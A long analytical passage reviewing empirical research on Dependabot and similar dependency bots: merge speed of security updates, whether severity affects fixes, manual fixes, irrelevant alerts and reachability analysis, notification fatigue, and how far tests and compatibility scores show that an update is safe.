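In the survey by He and colleagues, 73% of developers agreed that they give a pull request higher priority if it updates a vulnerable dependency. Most also disagreed that such pull requests take more work. But their projects' records don't show faster merges:

| Type of update | Merged | Median days to merge | Mean days to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70.13% | 0.18 | 1.76 |
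| Security, with version updates configured | 73.71% | 0.18 | 3.45 |
| Security, without version updates configured | 76.01% | 0.76 | 8.15 |

In projects that had configured version updates, the median security update took about four hours to merge, the same as the median routine update. The mean was higher for security updates because a minority of them merged very slowly. He et al. describe security updates as much slower whether or not version updates were configured, with a Cliff's delta of 0.87. That figure can't be right for projects with version updates configured. If two groups have the same median, the routine update must be the slower one in at least a quarter of random pairs, so Cliff's delta can't exceed 0.5.

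The slowest group, 64% of the security updates, consists of pull requests opened before a project configured version updates or after it stopped using them. The team may not have been paying much attention to the bot at those times, so part of the overall delay comes from when the pull requests arrived, not from how developers felt about security.

Another likely cause is that teams that update promptly never receive many of the security pull requests. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined vulnerabilities in Maven libraries and found that the fixed release came out before the vulnerability was publicly listed in about 82% of cases. A team that adopts new releases quickly will therefore often have the fix before Dependabot can open a security update for it. As a result, security updates go disproportionately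 to dependencies that are already out of date, in some cases because they are hard to update.

He and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that developers see some vulnerabilities as irrelevant. One respondent wanted Dependabot to ignore vulnerabilities in development tools that never run in the finished product. This is plausible, but it rests on one person's comment, and none of these studies compared merge times for development tools and production code. Many routine updates are also for development tools, and developers merge routine updates quickly, so an update can't be slow just because it is for a development tool.

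### Does severity matter?

To find out what predicts a fast merge, Alfadel and colleagues took the 8,506 merged security updates and called a merge fast if it came within four days, as about three quarters did. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α(project) + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

Here *p* is the probability of a fast merge, the *x* values describe the update and the project, and α is the intercept, which varies by project. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which that predictor multiplies the odds of a fast merge. For numerical predictors, the factor applies to an increase of one standard deviation.

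| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds of a fast merge multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-merge switched on | 1.32 | 3.7 | < 0.001 |
| Commits in the past month | 0.71 | 2.0 | < 0.001 |
| Share of earlier security updates merged | 0.63 | 1.9 | < 0.001 |
| Age of the project | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.037 |
| Number of dependencies | −0.23 | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Severity of the vulnerability | – | – | 0.683 |
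| Major, minor or patch update | – | – | 0.588 |

An update with a 50% chance of a fast merge without auto-merge would have a 79% chance with it. Neither severity nor the size of the version change made a detectable difference. The model explained 67% of the variation when it allowed for differences between projects, but only 22% when it did not. The project was therefore a better predictor of a fast merge than any measured feature of the update itself.

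Mohayeji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about severity. They tracked each vulnerability from the day Dependabot opened its pull request until someone fixed it, whether through that pull request or another way. A low-severity vulnerability was 2.3 times as likely as a critical one to remain unfixed after a year. The differences between severity levels were all statistically significant except the one between low and moderate.

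Differences in method help reconcile these results. Alfadel and colleagues included only updates that developers eventually merged, so they couldn't detect whether severity affected the decision to merge. They also studied a version of the bot that could merge its own pull requests when tests passed, and those automatic merges would not prioritize critical updates. Mohayeji and colleagues included vulnerabilities that nobody fixed but, unlike the regression, didn't adjust for differences between projects.

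Rebatchi and colleagues also found that severity was associated with both the decision to merge and the time taken, but with hundreds of thousands of pull requests, even a small difference would be statistically significant. Developers seem to take severity into account, but not enough to reliably remove critical vulnerabilities. Even in the active projects that Mohayeji and colleagues selected, about 18% of all vulnerabilities lasted more than a year.

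### Fixes that developers make by hand

Developers may fix a vulnerability themselves without merging Dependabot's security update. To find out how often they did, Mohayeji and colleagues looked at the code as it stood when Dependabot opened each pull request and listed the known vulnerabilities in the dependency. They then searched the project's later history for the first commit that removed each one. They credited the fix to Dependabot if it had written that commit, and to a developer otherwise.

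Of 4,978 vulnerabilities, developers fixed 53.48% by merging the bot's pull request, fixed 30.27% by hand, and left 16.25% unfixed. Counting only merges would miss more than a third of the fixes.

Manual fixes came much later than merged security updates. About half of the merged updates went in within a day, and another quarter within eleven days. Only 18% of the manual fixes came within a day, and half took at least a month and a half. This doesn't show that working by hand causes the delay. Once a developer merges an easy update, there is nothing left to fix by hand, so the manual group contains more of the difficult and neglected cases. In the extended version of the study, *Securing Dependencies* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2025), 6.78% of manual fixes involved a new major version, compared with 4.65% of the bot's.

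Dependabot may still have influenced some of the manual fixes. Mohayeji and colleagues found 220 manual fixes (14.6%) in which the developer had installed exactly the version Dependabot proposed even though a newer one was available. Only five of the commit messages mentioned Dependabot or one of its security updates, so the matching versions are weak evidence at best. The count also excludes developers who acted on Dependabot's advice but chose the latest version.

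The same researchers found no project that reversed a merged security update during the year they studied, whereas downgrades were frequent in the Greenkeeper projects. This may partly be because security updates move only to the lowest safe version, but the two studies also counted reversals differently.

Rebatchi and colleagues report two much longer delays, which mostly reflect how long it takes people to discover and repair flaws in libraries. Vulnerabilities stayed hidden in projects for an average of 512 days, and patches took an average of 362 days to become public. Both periods begin when the project first adopts the vulnerable version, long before Dependabot can propose an update. For security updates that a person merged, the median wait after Dependabot opened the pull request was two days and the mean was about 20.

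### What merge rates miss

Hasan and colleagues looked for security updates in the code instead of relying on pull requests. For 832 publicly listed vulnerabilities in Maven libraries, they identified 1,677 cases, in 742 projects, where they could date the commit that adopted a fixed release. They found no linked pull request or issue for 699 of these cases (41.7%). A study based on pull requests could have included at most 54.1% of the fixes.

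Merge lag leaves out most of the wait for a security fix, which came before a pull request or issue was opened. Among the cases with a linked pull request or issue, 687 followed one of the two most common sequences of events. In one, the typical pull request or issue was opened 105 days after the vulnerability was publicly listed, and the fix went in the same day. In the other, it was opened after 57.5 days, and the fix took another six.

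Developers also rarely seemed to be responding to the vulnerability. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 linked pull requests and issues and found that only 12 mentioned it, including five of the 102 that developers had opened. The rest looked like ordinary maintenance, which is consistent with the median delay of 88 days among projects that adopted the fix after the public listing.

If most fixes arrive this way, a bot's routine updates may protect a project better than its security updates do. The Maven data point in that direction:

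| Dependabot use when the project adopted the fix | Cases | Median days after the fixed release | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of it | 993 | 110.6 | 52.9% |
| Pull requests, but no version updates configured | 542 | 73.2 | 46.9% |
| Version updates configured | 142 | 10.4 | 31.0% |

Hasan and colleagues suggest that version updates can arrive sooner because security updates must wait for a published advisory. That advantage may be smaller now, since version updates have a default waiting period that doesn't apply to security updates. The last group is also small, and almost a third of its fixes still took more than three months.

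### Why the 9-day figure doesn't prove that bots speed up fixes

In the sample of 171, projects adopted bot-opened updates 9 days after the fixed release and developer-opened updates 89 days after it. This difference does not show that using a bot makes a project adopt fixes ten times as fast.

The comparison's main flaw is that it includes only updates that succeeded. Suppose a bot opens ten pull requests. The team merges the five easy ones after 5 days. The other five require changes to the project's own code, so a developer makes those updates in separate pull requests 90 days later. Because the comparison leaves out the bot's five unmerged pull requests, the bot's updates appear to take 5 days and the developer's 90, even though the same team handled all ten updates and the difference comes entirely from how hard they were.

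As with Greenkeeper, teams that use bots may already be more careful about their dependencies. The sample also deliberately includes extra cases from the less common groups. Projects that had adopted the fix before the public listing make up 11% of the linked cases but 31% of the sample, so the overall figures of 9 and 89 days aren't averages for all the linked cases. Bots were faster within every group, so the sampling doesn't explain why they were faster overall.

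A fairer comparison with projects that have no bot would include all vulnerabilities in projects that have one, even those where developers ignored its pull requests. *Managing Software Component Quality with Automation* does roughly this for 476,738 vulnerable dependencies in JavaScript packages. At any given moment, a package that had adopted Dependabot was about 2.5 times as likely as others to fix a remaining vulnerability. If those chances stayed constant over time, a fix would take 40% as long (1/2.5), which matches the paper's description of adopters as 60% faster.

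Even so, adopters took a median of 82 days per fix. The paper attributes the remaining delay partly to slow handling of proposed changes and the difficulty of checking compatibility. Some of the 2.5-fold difference may also come from differences between owners who adopt a bot and those who don't.

I think bots probably speed up fixes somewhat, because they shorten the wait for a pull request, where most of the delay occurs. But the speedup is probably much closer to 2.5-fold than to tenfold.

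### Irrelevant alerts

A project can contain a vulnerable package without being vulnerable itself. It may use the package only during development, no longer use it, or never call the function that contains the flaw. A scanner that only compares version numbers will raise an alert in all of these cases.

Developers give irrelevance in this sense as a reason for not merging, though it's unclear what share of alerts are irrelevant. Mohayeji and colleagues found 213 cases in which a developer had explained their response to a security update. In 39 of them (18%), the explanation was about how the project used the dependency, typically that it didn't use it. Compatibility problems were more common, at 59 cases. In 11 cases, developers had deleted their lockfiles to stop the alerts, which hides indirect dependencies from the scanner without making them safer. Most unmerged updates had no explanation,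 and these proportions may not apply to them.

In a survey by Rebatchi and colleagues, 14 of 18 developers said they left security updates open because they were low priority, and nine said that keeping the current version would do little harm. Twelve said they didn't have enough time. With so few respondents, the survey is more useful for identifying reasons than for ranking them.

The news summary *Go developer questions effectiveness of Dependabot* describes an extreme case raised by the programmer Filippo Valsorda. Dependabot sent pull requests and warnings to thousands of repositories over a fix that changed one line in a function most projects never call. Valsorda picked this single example to criticize the tool.

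Reachability analysis is meant to filter out such alerts. It checks whether any chain of function calls leads from the project's own code to the vulnerable function. If none does, developers can leave the alert until last.

GitHub has gradually added ways to prioritize Dependabot alerts. Its default ranking, introduced in *Dependabot alerts are now ranked by most important priority* (2022), relies mainly on a standard severity score but also considers reachability, meaning whether the project calls the vulnerable function, where GitHub can tell. In 2023, GitHub let teams write rules for dismissing alerts and choosing which ones lead to pull requests. It acknowledged long-running problems with false positives and alert fatigue but declined to rely too heavily on reachability or any other single criterion. *The Dependabot metrics page helps GHAS Code Security users prioritize their vulnerabilities*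 (2025) describes another filter, which narrows alerts by severity, the estimated likelihood of an attack and whether a patch exists. GitHub released reachability analysis for prioritizing alerts on October 28, 2026.

Competitors had moved earlier. Snyk (2025) announced that from November 2025 its reachability analysis would cover more than 98% of applicable vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript. The figure measures coverage, not accuracy, and Snyk says it is still working on false positives and false negatives.

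Filtering by reachability can hide a real vulnerability if the analysis misses a chain of calls. Rebatchi and colleagues also point out that malicious code can run while a package is being installed, so even a package that the project never uses can be dangerous. It is still an open question whether developers fix serious vulnerabilities sooner once the irrelevant ones are filtered out.

### The pause on inactive repositories

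GitHub said in *Dependabot alerts will pause on inactive repositories* (November 10, 2026) that vulnerability discovery and alert volume were "growing quickly", but gave no figures. From December 8, 2026, it will turn off Dependabot alerts on most repositories that have had no activity for a year.

Pushing code to any branch, creating the repository and turning on alerts all count as activity. GitHub will archive the existing alerts, then restore them if someone pushes new code or turns alerts back on. Repositories will keep their alerts if their organization enforces a security configuration with alerts enabled, or if their company doesn't let repository administrators control the setting.

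GitHub says the change is meant to keep Dependabot fast and reliable for repositories in active development. It won't reduce the number of alerts that active teams have to read. But it could raise GitHub-wide merge rates for security updates even if developers behave the same way, because inactive repositories, where these updates are most likely to go unanswered, would no longer receive them.

Losing alerts is a problem for software that people still use but nobody is changing. A small library may need no new code for years and still have thousands of users. *Managing Software Component Quality with Automation* attributes part of Dependabot's benefit to drawing developers back to stale or inactive packages. But after a year without activity, most developers of such packages will no longer get the alert that might have brought them back.

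## Does the volume wear developers down?

The volume wears down some developers, but not most. In a survey of Dependabot users, about a third agreed that the bot often opens more pull requests than they can handle, and nearly half disagreed. Many teams change the settings to make the bot quieter. About one in nine of the projects in He and colleagues' sample removed it, usually in favor of another bot. No published study seems to have tested whether the same team merges fewer updates, or checks them less carefully, when the bot opens more pull requests.

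Notification fatigue is the tendency to ignore or resent a bot's messages because there are too many of them. Ignoring messages and resenting them require different evidence. Surveys and interviews can detect resentment, while project histories show when a team changed the bot's settings or removed it, though seldom why. Neither source shows whether a tired developer still reads a change before merging it.

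### What developers say

Mirhosseini and Parnin surveyed seven Greenkeeper users and 55 developers recruited through programming forums and contacts at large companies. Respondents expected to ignore a tool that announced new versions, or to grow annoyed with it, and complained of "too many darn notifications". Some of them may have been predicting their reaction, since they could take part without having used such a bot. Just over half (54%) preferred a passive display, such as a badge or dashboard, to an automated mechanism.

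The developers' biggest concerns were breaking changes, understanding what a change would do, and the work of adapting their code. They ranked checking for new versions last. Dependency bots automate that checking, but every pull request still raises the three bigger concerns.

A survey by He and colleagues covered 131 developers who knew Dependabot well, having interacted with it a median of 410 times. Of these, 31.1% agreed that Dependabot often opens more pull requests than they can handle, 47.0% disagreed and 22.0% were neutral. Strong disagreement was the most common answer, at 26.5%. About three quarters agreed that the pull requests don't take much work to review and merge.

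These figures could be too high or too low. Only 10.7% of the developers who received the survey replied. He et al. deliberately contacted some people who had removed Dependabot from a project, which may have raised the share of complaints. But the sample leaves out most teams that gave up on the bot early, which may have lowered it. Even in a random sample of this size, the 31.1% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

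In *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people who had experience with bots on pull requests, including 18 project maintainers. Twelve interviewees named noise as a problem, more than named any other, and the researchers built a theory of noise from their accounts.

According to the theory, developers may perceive a bot as noisy when it acts too often or at bad times (mentioned by eight interviewees), writes long and cluttered comments (five), or does things nobody asked for (four). Whether they do depends partly on their experience and the project's norms. Eight interviewees said that having several bots in one project makes the noise worse, and one described a project with 30. The overload causes developers to miss colleagues' comments among the bot messages, or to stop work to check whether a notification came from a person. Some respond by changing the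 bot's settings. Others stop watching the project, which can also cut them off from news of their colleagues' work.

The interviews are better evidence of how noise works than of how common it is. Wessel and colleagues recruited partly from projects with three or more bots, so their interviewees probably had more exposure than most developers. The 24 bots also included some that report test coverage or close old issues. Complaints about noise may not closely reflect the actual workload. In earlier research that Wessel and colleagues cite, people wrote fewer comments on pull requests after projects adopted bots, but many developers didn't notice the drop.

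Developers also disagree about when a quieter bot should notify them. *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, 2022) quotes one who wanted to hear about a pull request only after all its tests had passed. A respondent in He and colleagues' survey wanted to hear only about pull requests whose tests had failed. Presumably the first developer wants to merge good updates without waiting for test results, and the second would be happy not to see good updates before they are merged.

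### Fatigue or fear of breakage?

Update suspicion, a reluctance to merge updates for fear that they will break the project, can look like fatigue because both leave pull requests unmerged. Mirhosseini and Parnin treat them as separate problems. They give the example of a developer who updated a .NET library for its bug fixes, ran into new bugs, and now asks, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" Unlike fatigue, which can set in even if every update is harmless, suspicion can result from a single bad update.

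Good evidence that an update is safe should reduce suspicion but not fatigue, because a safe update produces as many notifications as a risky one. He and colleagues' survey points more toward suspicion. Most respondents said they respond quickly to safe updates and put off the others, which they couldn't do if they had stopped paying attention. But they were describing their own habits, and most of them still used the bot.

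The Greenkeeper pull requests that passed their tests but went unmerged are harder to interpret, because merge records don't show why they weren't merged. Developers may have been tired of the notifications or not trusted their own tests, or a newer release may have made the pull request obsolete before they got to it.

Fatigue and suspicion can also make each other worse. The time a team spends on updates is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the time each one takes. Suspicion increases the time per update, because a developer who expects trouble will read the release notes and test the update by hand. A team that can handle many trusted updates, or a few suspect ones, may still be unable to handle many suspect ones.

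### Changes to the settings

Teams' settings from early 2022 show little sign of fatigue. A study by He et al. examined 3,921 configurations from 1,588 projects, since a project can have one for each package system. The bot checked for updates daily in 56.2% of the configurations and monthly in only 7.0%. The limit on open pull requests was above the default of five in 35.8% and below it in 2.3%. In 86.7%, the team had not restricted which dependencies the bot could update.

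The way teams changed these settings over time gives more support to the idea of fatigue. Of the full sample of 1,823 projects, 776 (42.57%) had changed at least one of the settings that He and colleagues studied. Teams lengthened the interval between checks more often than they shortened it, and 336 projects (18%) lengthened it at least once. Teams also added dependencies to the ignore list more often than they removed them. Of the changes teams made to the open pull request limit more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it. He and colleagues conclude that teams start out ambitious, then feel overwhelmed and cut back.

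In commit messages, one team said it ignored certain packages "to stop noise", and another said it allowed only one open pull request at a time for the same reason. About half of the survey respondents also said they had configured the bot to make it less noisy.

But 37.5% of the later changes to the limit raised it. A cut from 20 to 10 also counts as lowering the limit, although 10 is still twice the default. Since so many limits were above the default and so few below it, a good share of the cuts probably left the limit above the default. Teams ignore dependencies for other reasons too, such as staying compatible with older software.

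A recent example is GCToolkit, a Microsoft library for analyzing how Java programs manage memory. According to GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026), 92 of the library's 578 commits were Dependabot updates, including 61 in the 12 months to July 2026. The team reduced the noise by switching from daily to monthly checks and grouping updates, even though it also had the bot start updating Java libraries, which the old configuration had left out. GitHub warns that "noise is how important updates get ignored", but doesn't measure how often that happens.

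### Projects that dropped Dependabot

In He and colleagues' sample, 206 projects (11.3%) removed Dependabot's configuration file for reasons other than a reorganization or the end of maintenance. Octokit, which makes GitHub's official client libraries, made 26 of these removals in December 2020, so not all 206 were separate decisions.

Only 27 of the 206 projects recorded why they had removed the bot, and some gave more than one reason:

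| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| Notification fatigue | 9 |
| No grouped updates | 7 |
| Problems with a package manager | 7 |
| Too few configuration options | 5 |
| No auto-merge | 3 |
| Heavy use of CI | 3 |
| Bugs in Dependabot | 2 |
| Poor support for branches | 1 |
| No way to change custom files | 1 |

One of the developers who cited fatigue wrote of "going mad with dependabot alerts which are annoying and pointless". Complaints about the lack of grouping and heavy CI use are also largely about volume. Depending on how much these reasons overlap, volume contributed to 9 to 19 of the 27 removals. If these 27 are typical of the other removals, volume contributed to removals in about 4% to 8% of all projects in the sample. The true figure may be lower, because annoyed developers are probably more likely than others to write down their reasons.

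Most of these teams kept using automation. Of the 206 projects, 141 (68.4%) moved to another bot or to their own automated scripts. Of those, 122 chose Renovate, which already offered grouping and auto-merge. The other 65 projects, or 3.6% of the sample, had no known replacement. That count may be too high, because He and colleagues counted a new bot as a replacement only if the project's records named or showed the switch, or if the bot arrived within 30 days of the removal. These teams seem to have objected mostly to how Dependabot delivered updates, rather than to getting updates from a bot.

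More than 85% of the removals came over 90 days after adoption. Fatigue that builds up slowly could explain this, but so could He and colleagues' selection rules. The minimum of ten merged pull requests excludes most teams that quit within weeks. The data also cover about 20 months, so an early adopter that left on a random day in that period would have had about an 85% chance of leaving after the first 90 days.

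Since January 2023, Dependabot has paused itself in projects that ignore it. GitHub's *A smarter, quieter Dependabot* (2023) announced the change and reported that the bot had opened more than 75 million pull requests in 2022. The bot pauses when it has open pull requests and, for 90 days, nobody has merged or closed one, changed its settings or given it a command. Merging or closing one of its pull requests restarts it. A team that ignores the bot completely therefore now receives fewer pull requests without removing it, so a count of deleted configuration files would miss such teams.

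### False alarms from Greenkeeper

Developers may also start ignoring a bot because its warnings are often wrong. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) studied four years of warnings from Greenkeeper, which were issue reports rather than pull requests. When a library published a release that a project's version range already allowed, Greenkeeper tested it on a separate branch. If the project's CI failed, the bot opened an issue, because anyone who installed the project might now get a broken version.

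The study covers 93,196 of these reports in 9,632 projects, an average of about ten per project. From Greenkeeper's first report onward, its reports made up about half of all issues in the projects, or 41.7% in projects with at least the median number of issues. The figure of one half appears to be an average across projects, many of which had few issues. Greenkeeper's share of all issues in the data is only 14%, though that total seems to include issues from before it arrived. Its reports seem to have stood out most in projects with little other activity.

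Developers called the reports false alarms in 19.8% of their comments on them. But they commented on only 9.3% of the reports, compared with 74.6% of other issues, so those comments may not be representative.

Greenkeeper's attempts to repair the problem are a better guide to the number of false alarms. For about 80% of the reports, the bot pinned the dependency to the exact version the project had used before and reran the tests. If the new release had caused the failure, the tests should then have passed. They did in only 32% of the attempts, so the failures in the other 68% probably had another cause.

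Rombaut and colleagues read the build logs for 381 of the 51,720 failed attempts. The most common causes of failure were violations of syntax, style or other project rules (17.6%), failures in the project's own tests (13.6%) and incompatible versions of other software (13.4%). The failed attempts cover 55% of all reports, so the share of false alarms was probably closer to half than to a fifth.

Even so, the reports didn't pile up any more than other issues did. Projects closed 82.3% of them, compared with 79.8% of their other issues. Among the more popular published packages, the median report took six days to close, about as long as other issues. Some projects have bots that close issues automatically, though, so developers may not have read every closed report. Developers hadn't responded in any way to 99% of the reports that stayed open.

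Greenkeeper also added to the noise by commenting on its own reports. It wrote 96.8% of all the comments on them, and it commented again whenever the library published another release while the report was open. If the original report was a false alarm, it usually posted another message after each new release saying that the tests were still failing.

### How much reading is it?

One respondent to He and colleagues' survey described "merging with Dependabot like 60 deps a day" with no way to tell whether hackers had published some of the new versions. At five minutes each, reading 60 updates would take five hours. A developer with only half an hour a day for updates could spend 30 seconds on each.

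The five-minute figure is an assumption, and while that is plenty of time to review a one-line fix, it is far too little to inspect a large release for malicious code. The respondent wanted a central authority whose staff would check new releases for everyone, and didn't propose to read more.

Most projects receive far fewer updates than this:

| Case | Updates | Reading time at 1 minute each | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
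|---|---|---|---|
| GCToolkit, merged updates only | 61 a year | 1 hour a year | 5 hours a year |
| Median project in He and colleagues' sample | At least 10 a month | 10 minutes a month | 50 minutes a month |
| Hypothetical project with 60 dependencies and monthly releases | 60 a month | 1 hour a month | 5 hours a month |
| Survey respondent | 60 a day | 1 hour a day | 5 hours a day |

At five minutes each, a developer could read ten updates a month in under an hour. But many developers look after more than one project. The Deliveroo team that Tanna described had about 30 repositories. If each received ten updates a month, the team would need 25 hours a month to read all 300.

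Reading time also leaves out interruptions. GCToolkit's 61 updates would take only about five hours a year to read, yet GitHub presents them as a burden. Spread evenly, they would interrupt someone more than once a week, and each needs a test run and a merge. The complaints that Wessel and colleagues collected are mostly about such disruption, which may be why some developers find the bot tiring even when there is little to read in total.

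### Does more volume mean less care?

No published study of Dependabot or Renovate appears to have tested fatigue directly, by following the same project over time and measuring whether developers merge fewer updates, or check them less carefully, in periods when the bot opens more. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, published in September 2026, still relies on the Greenkeeper studies and the research on bot noise to describe the burden of notifications.

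Merge rates alone can't show whether the volume of pull requests wears developers down. The bots limit the number of open pull requests, so merging some makes room for more, and volume and merging can rise together whether or not anyone is tired. A burst of releases raises volume but lowers the merge rate, even if the team is as attentive as before, because newer pull requests replace older ones before they are merged.

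Fatigue could even raise the merge rate, if tired developers merge updates without looking at them. Valsorda (2026), in *Turn Dependabot Off*, argues that teams that get constant low-value alerts tend to merge updates routinely and do nothing more, though a real vulnerability may also require them to update their running systems, replace passwords and keys, and warn users. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language and has seen many of these alerts, but supports the argument with a single case and no data on how teams respond.

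Comparisons between projects give conflicting results. In the regression by Alfadel and colleagues, projects with more dependencies were less likely to merge a security update quickly. But NestJS, one of the busiest projects in Estevão and colleagues' data, merged a larger share of Dependabot's pull requests than the sample as a whole. Neither result is strong evidence about fatigue, because projects that receive many updates differ from others in many other ways.

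Research on changes written by people suggests that a heavier load slows reviewers down. In *Pull Request Latency Explained* (2021), pull requests took longer to resolve when the project had more of them open. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a Microsoft tool that chose reviewers partly by how many reviews they already had open. Reviews took 14% to 21% less time, depending on the project. Ericsson evaluated a tool with a similar aim on 47 changes, found that it reduced neither delays nor workload, and decided not to adopt it.

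There is less evidence on whether volume makes developers review less carefully. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had done more reviews in total were less likely to catch the defect, and the study recommends balancing the load to avoid "review fatigue". But the total number of reviews reflects experience as well as workload, and the busiest reviewers may also get the hardest changes.

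Two studies of AI-written changes come closer to testing whether developers wear down over time, though neither is about dependency bots. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares a set of projects with an estimate of what would have happened if developers had not adopted AI tools. The number of pull requests rose, and the share merged was about 1% lower than estimated. For people who contributed only once, it was 18% lower. Tired reviewers or worse pull requests could explain this.

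*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests doubled, and the merge rate barely changed. But the company also began automating its reviews during that period, so the steady merge rate doesn't mean people were checking the code as closely as before.

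## What do developers check before they merge?

Developers say they mostly check whether their tests pass. A bot's pull request doesn't show what changed in the dependency's code, so nobody can judge an update from the diff alone. Developers can also consult Dependabot's compatibility score, the release notes and the version number, or trust that someone at the library reviewed the code. None of these reliably reveals a harmful change, and the compatibility score is usually unavailable.

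### The change that the diff leaves out

Mirhosseini and Parnin describe how version 2.1 of the MongoDB database driver for JavaScript changed the format for specifying a sort order from a list of objects to a list of lists. Programs that used the old format had to be edited, even though 2.1 was only a minor release. But a pull request that updates the driver from 2.0 to 2.1 may edit only one line of the manifest, and a reviewer could read the whole pull request without learning that the format had changed.

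The code change hidden in an update is often short enough to read. Using data through December 2021, Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined up to ten recent updates for each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four package registries. The median update changed 51 lines of code, or 25 for npm packages. They compared each release only with the one before it, so a pull request that skips several releases would bring in more changes.

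Finding the right code to read is harder. Developers install a package from the registry but would normally read its source code on GitHub. The two don't always match, so a developer who reads only the repository can miss code that the update installs. Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of updates included at least one file that was missing from the source repository. For npm and for PyPI, the main Python registry, the share was about 34%. Most of these files are probably harmless. In npm, 89.4% were JavaScript files, which publishers often generate from the source when they build a package.

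The developer must then work out whether the project uses the part that changed. Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, did this for 22 Dependabot pull requests in popular Java projects in April 2020. They compared the library's old and new source code, consulted its changelog and tests, and traced how the project used the changed functions. They reviewed about two pull requests a day and report that the work took one to four hours, but don't make clear whether that was per pull request or per day. Each pull request therefore took between about half an hour and four hours, so a project with ten updates a month would need 5 to 40 hours of reading. A maintainer who already knew the project would be faster, and they spent part of the time writing up their findings as comments.

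GitHub's *Shifting supply chain security left with dependency review* (2020) says that developers with hundreds of dependencies struggle to find and review the relevant information about each. To help them, GitHub offers a view of the pull request that lists the changed dependencies, their release dates, how many projects use them and any known vulnerabilities (GitHub, *reviewing dependency changes in a pull request*). These facts help a developer judge a package's reputation, but they don't show what the new code does.

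### Passing tests

Automatic tests save developers most of this work. If a project still passes its tests with the new version installed, the update probably hasn't broken anything that the tests check. Developers who told He and colleagues that they respond quickly to safe updates seem to have meant updates that pass their tests. The question didn't specify this, but some of the written answers support this reading. One developer wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". Six respondents thought Dependabot works well only in projects with good tests.

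Many projects have no test results to rely on. In He and colleagues' data, 71.1% of Dependabot's pull requests had a CI result. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan, 2024) reports a share of only 38% among 579,206 pull requests collected from June 2017 to June 2021. Its 7,733 projects all had at least 100 commits, but they weren't required to have merged any Dependabot pull requests, which may explain part of the difference.

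A passing CI result can also be weak evidence that an update is compatible. Rombaut and colleagues sorted the checks by name. Of those they could classify, 58.1% built the project, 17.2% ran tests, 7.0% looked for problems such as bad code style, and 11.2% did nothing to show whether an update was compatible, such as adding a label to the pull request. Many teams run their tests as part of the build, so the share of checks that include tests is higher than 17.2%. Only about 1% of the pull requests that counted towards compatibility scores had no checks that could help show compatibility, but 94% of those pull requests passed.

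Even real tests may never run the code that an update changes. Hejderup and Gousios measured this in 521 Java projects that displayed signs of good testing practice. They listed the library functions that each project's code could call, ran the project's tests, and recorded which of those functions the tests reached:

dependency coverage = library functions the tests reached / library functions the project could call

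The median project's tests ran 58% of the functions in its direct dependencies. So in half of the projects, at least 42% of the library functions that the code called directly could change without any test running them. With indirect dependencies included, the median fell to about 21%. That figure may be too low, because the method counts some calls that can never happen in practice.

Tests can also run a function without checking its result. Hejderup and Gousios planted more than 1.1 million small faults in the libraries of 262 projects, for example by replacing "greater than" with "not equal to", and reran the tests. Although they planted faults only in functions that the tests reached, the tests caught an average of just 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% in indirect ones. In a quarter of the projects, however, the tests caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies.

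Together, these two results suggest that tests would catch only about 26% of the faults in a project's direct library functions, since they reach 55% of those functions on average and catch 47% of the faults there. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of projects. Real releases are also safer than the planted faults suggest, because publishers usually test a library before they release it, and many of these faults would fail the library's own tests. The experiment does not measure how often real releases contain faults.

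Hejderup and Gousios judged 15 of the 22 real pull requests safe and four unsafe, while the other three updated a dependency that the project didn't use. Tests passed for three of the four unsafe updates and failed for one of the 15 safe ones. The maintainers confirmed only one of the four unsafe cases, an update to Apache's commons-lang3 library that changed how it calculates the similarity of two pieces of text. With so few cases, the share of unsafe updates is very uncertain. It's probably lower among Dependabot's pull requests as a whole, because Hejderup and Gousios left out test tools and build plugins.

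Hejderup and Gousios also wrote a program, Uppdatera, that compares two versions of a library and looks for a chain of calls from the project to any function whose behavior may have changed. It flagged all four unsafe updates, but also seven of the 15 safe ones. Many of the false alarms came from publishers reorganizing code without changing what it did. A developer who gets a warning on almost half of safe updates may well start to ignore the warnings.

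Developers sometimes merge pull requests that fail their tests. Greenkeeper's users merged only 2% of the pull requests whose builds failed, but Rombaut and colleagues found that developers merged 28% of the Dependabot pull requests that failed CI. The researchers suggest that these developers knew the update hadn't caused the failure. That's plausible, since most of the failures behind Greenkeeper's warnings probably had other causes. But the researchers didn't measure why developers merged, and some developers may have ignored a real problem.

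When an update breaks the build, a developer has to repair it. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) notes that Dependabot and Renovate change the version but don't fix the compilation errors that follow.

### Other projects' tests: the compatibility score

Dependabot's compatibility score draws on test results from other projects. When the bot proposes the same update to many projects, it records how many of them pass their tests:

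compatibility score = updates that passed / candidate updates × 100%

A candidate update moves the same library between the same two versions as the pull request being scored, in a project that has CI and whose tests passed before the update. It counts whether or not anyone merges it. Dependabot displays the score as "unknown" if there are fewer than five candidates.

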